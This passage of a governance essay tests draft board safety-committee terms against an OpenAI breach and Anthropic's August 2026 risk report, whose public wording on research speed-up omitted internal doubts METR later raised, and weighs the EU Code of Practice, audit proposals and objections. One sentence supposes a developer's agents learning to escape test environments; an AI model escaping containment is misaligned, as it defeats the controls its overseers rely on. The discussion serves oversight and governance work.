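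The fixed list of events matters here for the same reason. An executive who had to report only "significant" incidents could have decided that this one didn't qualify. Because a warning would count only after a named person had confirmed it, OpenAI could not have sent one email to a general address and waited.

The spending minimum would not have shortened any of these delays, and the ombudsperson could have helped only if an employee had noticed the breach and felt unable to report it in the usual way. The draft also would not have required OpenAI to tell the public immediately.

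### Anthropic's August risk report

The second test concerns a company that did publish its findings, but less candidly than in its internal version. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa quotes a more hesitant internal version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

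METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

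METR's own estimate is uncertain. It found that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions. After considering other evidence, most of it redacted, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

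So the public wording was defensible, but it left out the doubt a careful reader most needed to know about. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated that wording to investors the same day, three months before Anthropic's shares began trading.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | METR criticised the evidence in the same section of Anthropic's February report | The committee receives the full review, and each criticism becomes an open finding |
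| By 31 July | Anthropic was preparing the August report | The evaluator gives the committee a list of important differences between the public and private versions |
| By 7 August | Not public | The committee records a decision about the speed-up, since the estimate was above 1.5 |
| 14 August | Anthropic published the report | The report includes the doubt about the factor of 2, or the committee knows that it doesn't |
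| 5 November | METR published its findings, with redactions | The committee receives them without redactions |
| 8 November | Not public | The two-quarter limit expires for any criticism from May that is still open |

The comparison of the two versions would have been the most useful term. It would have shown directors the missing sentence before publication, 12 weeks before METR made the difference public. The committee might still have left the wording alone, but it could not have claimed later that it hadn't been told.

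The two-quarter rule, however, would have worked badly. In its May review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If Anthropic had left any of these criticisms unresolved, the committee would not have had to act until November, long after the next report. The rule should also require management to resolve any finding about a safety report, or explain why it hasn't, before publishing the next report on the same subject.

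The threshold for research speed depends on how the company measures speed. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. The committee would therefore have to choose the measure when it set the threshold, or management could pick whichever figure suited it.

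The public doesn't know what Anthropic's directors heard about the difference between the two versions. They may have read the private one, and if so, they knew more than investors did. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not when he wrote. The draft terms would make outside review automatic.

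Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

### Published proposals

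The closest published equivalent to the draft is probably the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It calls for a board-level body, such as a risk committee, to oversee severe risks, and for someone, such as a head of internal audit, to check whether the company's risk management works.

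The code sets deadlines for a first report to regulators after a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, it would have expired on 17 August, two days after the draft's deadline for warning Services Australia. But the code's reports go to regulators, who can investigate or fine a company. Directors can stop a test the same afternoon, so they need to be told sooner, and they need to be told about events that have not yet hurt anyone.

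Jonas Schuett made the fullest case for internal audit in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). He proposes a team, independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board, that continually assesses how well a developer manages risk. The team could also give whistleblowers someone to contact. Schuett concedes that audits cost money, slow the company down and depend on auditors who are willing to find problems, and that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits.

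Because an auditor's job is to write findings down, the draft instead gives the whistleblowing role to an ombudsperson, whose job is to keep confidences. It also limits the audit to checking whether each safeguard is running, which is less ambitious than Schuett's version but easier for an auditor who doesn't know much about AI.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Noam Kolt and colleagues want developers to share safety information with governments, other developers and civil society. This would help when several companies face the same danger. For example, if one developer's agents learn to escape a common type of test environment, its competitors need to know. The draft does not cover such sharing and probably should, although a developer might fear giving away secrets or breaking competition law.

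Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society in 2023, and 98% agreed that developers of very advanced AI should commission outside audits of their models. The survey did not settle who should see the audit results before the company edits them.

### Objections to the draft

#### Directors may avoid written records

A one-page record of why directors let a dangerous project continue would be excellent evidence for a shareholder who later sued them. Lawyers might therefore advise the committee to write as little as possible, or might commission the reports themselves so that the company could withhold them as privileged.

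Directors who act honestly face less legal risk than it might seem. Zurn cites an earlier ruling that a failed attempt to fix a problem generally cannot show bad faith. A committee that considered a finding and chose a remedy would therefore have a good defence even if the remedy turned out to be wrong. Directors who received a notice and recorded nothing would be most at risk, and the draft is meant to discourage this.

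Privilege is a less serious problem here than in a lawsuit, because it does not stop directors from reading the reports. The draft also keeps the committee's reasons private and publishes only counts. But the draft can't stop directors from having the real discussion by telephone and recording only a bland version.

#### The experts may have ties to the industry

Few people understand these models well, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that a committee would oversee. Paul Christiano, who has held roles at both OpenAI and Anthropic, founded the organisation from which METR grew. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, but that Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

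Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would leave committees without the people best able to spot a misleading chart. The draft instead bars members from owning shares in competitors, requires them to disclose past income and reserves a seat for someone from outside the industry. Someone who has run safety at a nuclear plant, for example, may not know how a model works but will recognise when a safety finding has gone unresolved for too long. These rules address financial conflicts much better than friendships or shared assumptions, which may matter more in such a small field.

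#### Models change faster than committees meet

This objection is right about quarterly meetings. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. A finding about one model could stay open for two quarters while the company trained and deployed the next one.

The draft sets deadlines of hours or days for urgent matters and uses quarterly meetings mainly to review trends. But the two-quarter rule should probably expire earlier if the company starts using a new model. METR's assessment suggests a practical date for this, the day a model becomes available to most employees. Brinsa points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public still knows only the previous generation.

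Faster deadlines would require directors with other jobs to be available at short notice. A committee that makes a decision every week may also start to behave like management, and it would then be checking its own work. The committee's analysts could prepare the routine decisions, but someone would still have to read them carefully.

#### Directors owe their duties to the company

A safety committee doesn't change whom directors serve, and even at a public benefit corporation the public's interests compete with profit.

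The conflict is often smaller than it sounds, because a developer whose model breaks into a hospital network also loses customers and faces lawsuits. A company can also make specific promises to outsiders. Under the draft, an organisation like Services Australia could enforce its right to a warning without showing that the directors had neglected their duties.

But if a model is legal, profitable and dangerous mainly to other people, the committee could receive every notice on time, record its reasons and lawfully let the release go ahead. OpenAI's agreement with California goes further by barring directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety. A shareholder settlement is unlikely to include such a rule, since the people negotiating the settlement represent those interests. Governments would have to impose the rule or limit what developers may build.
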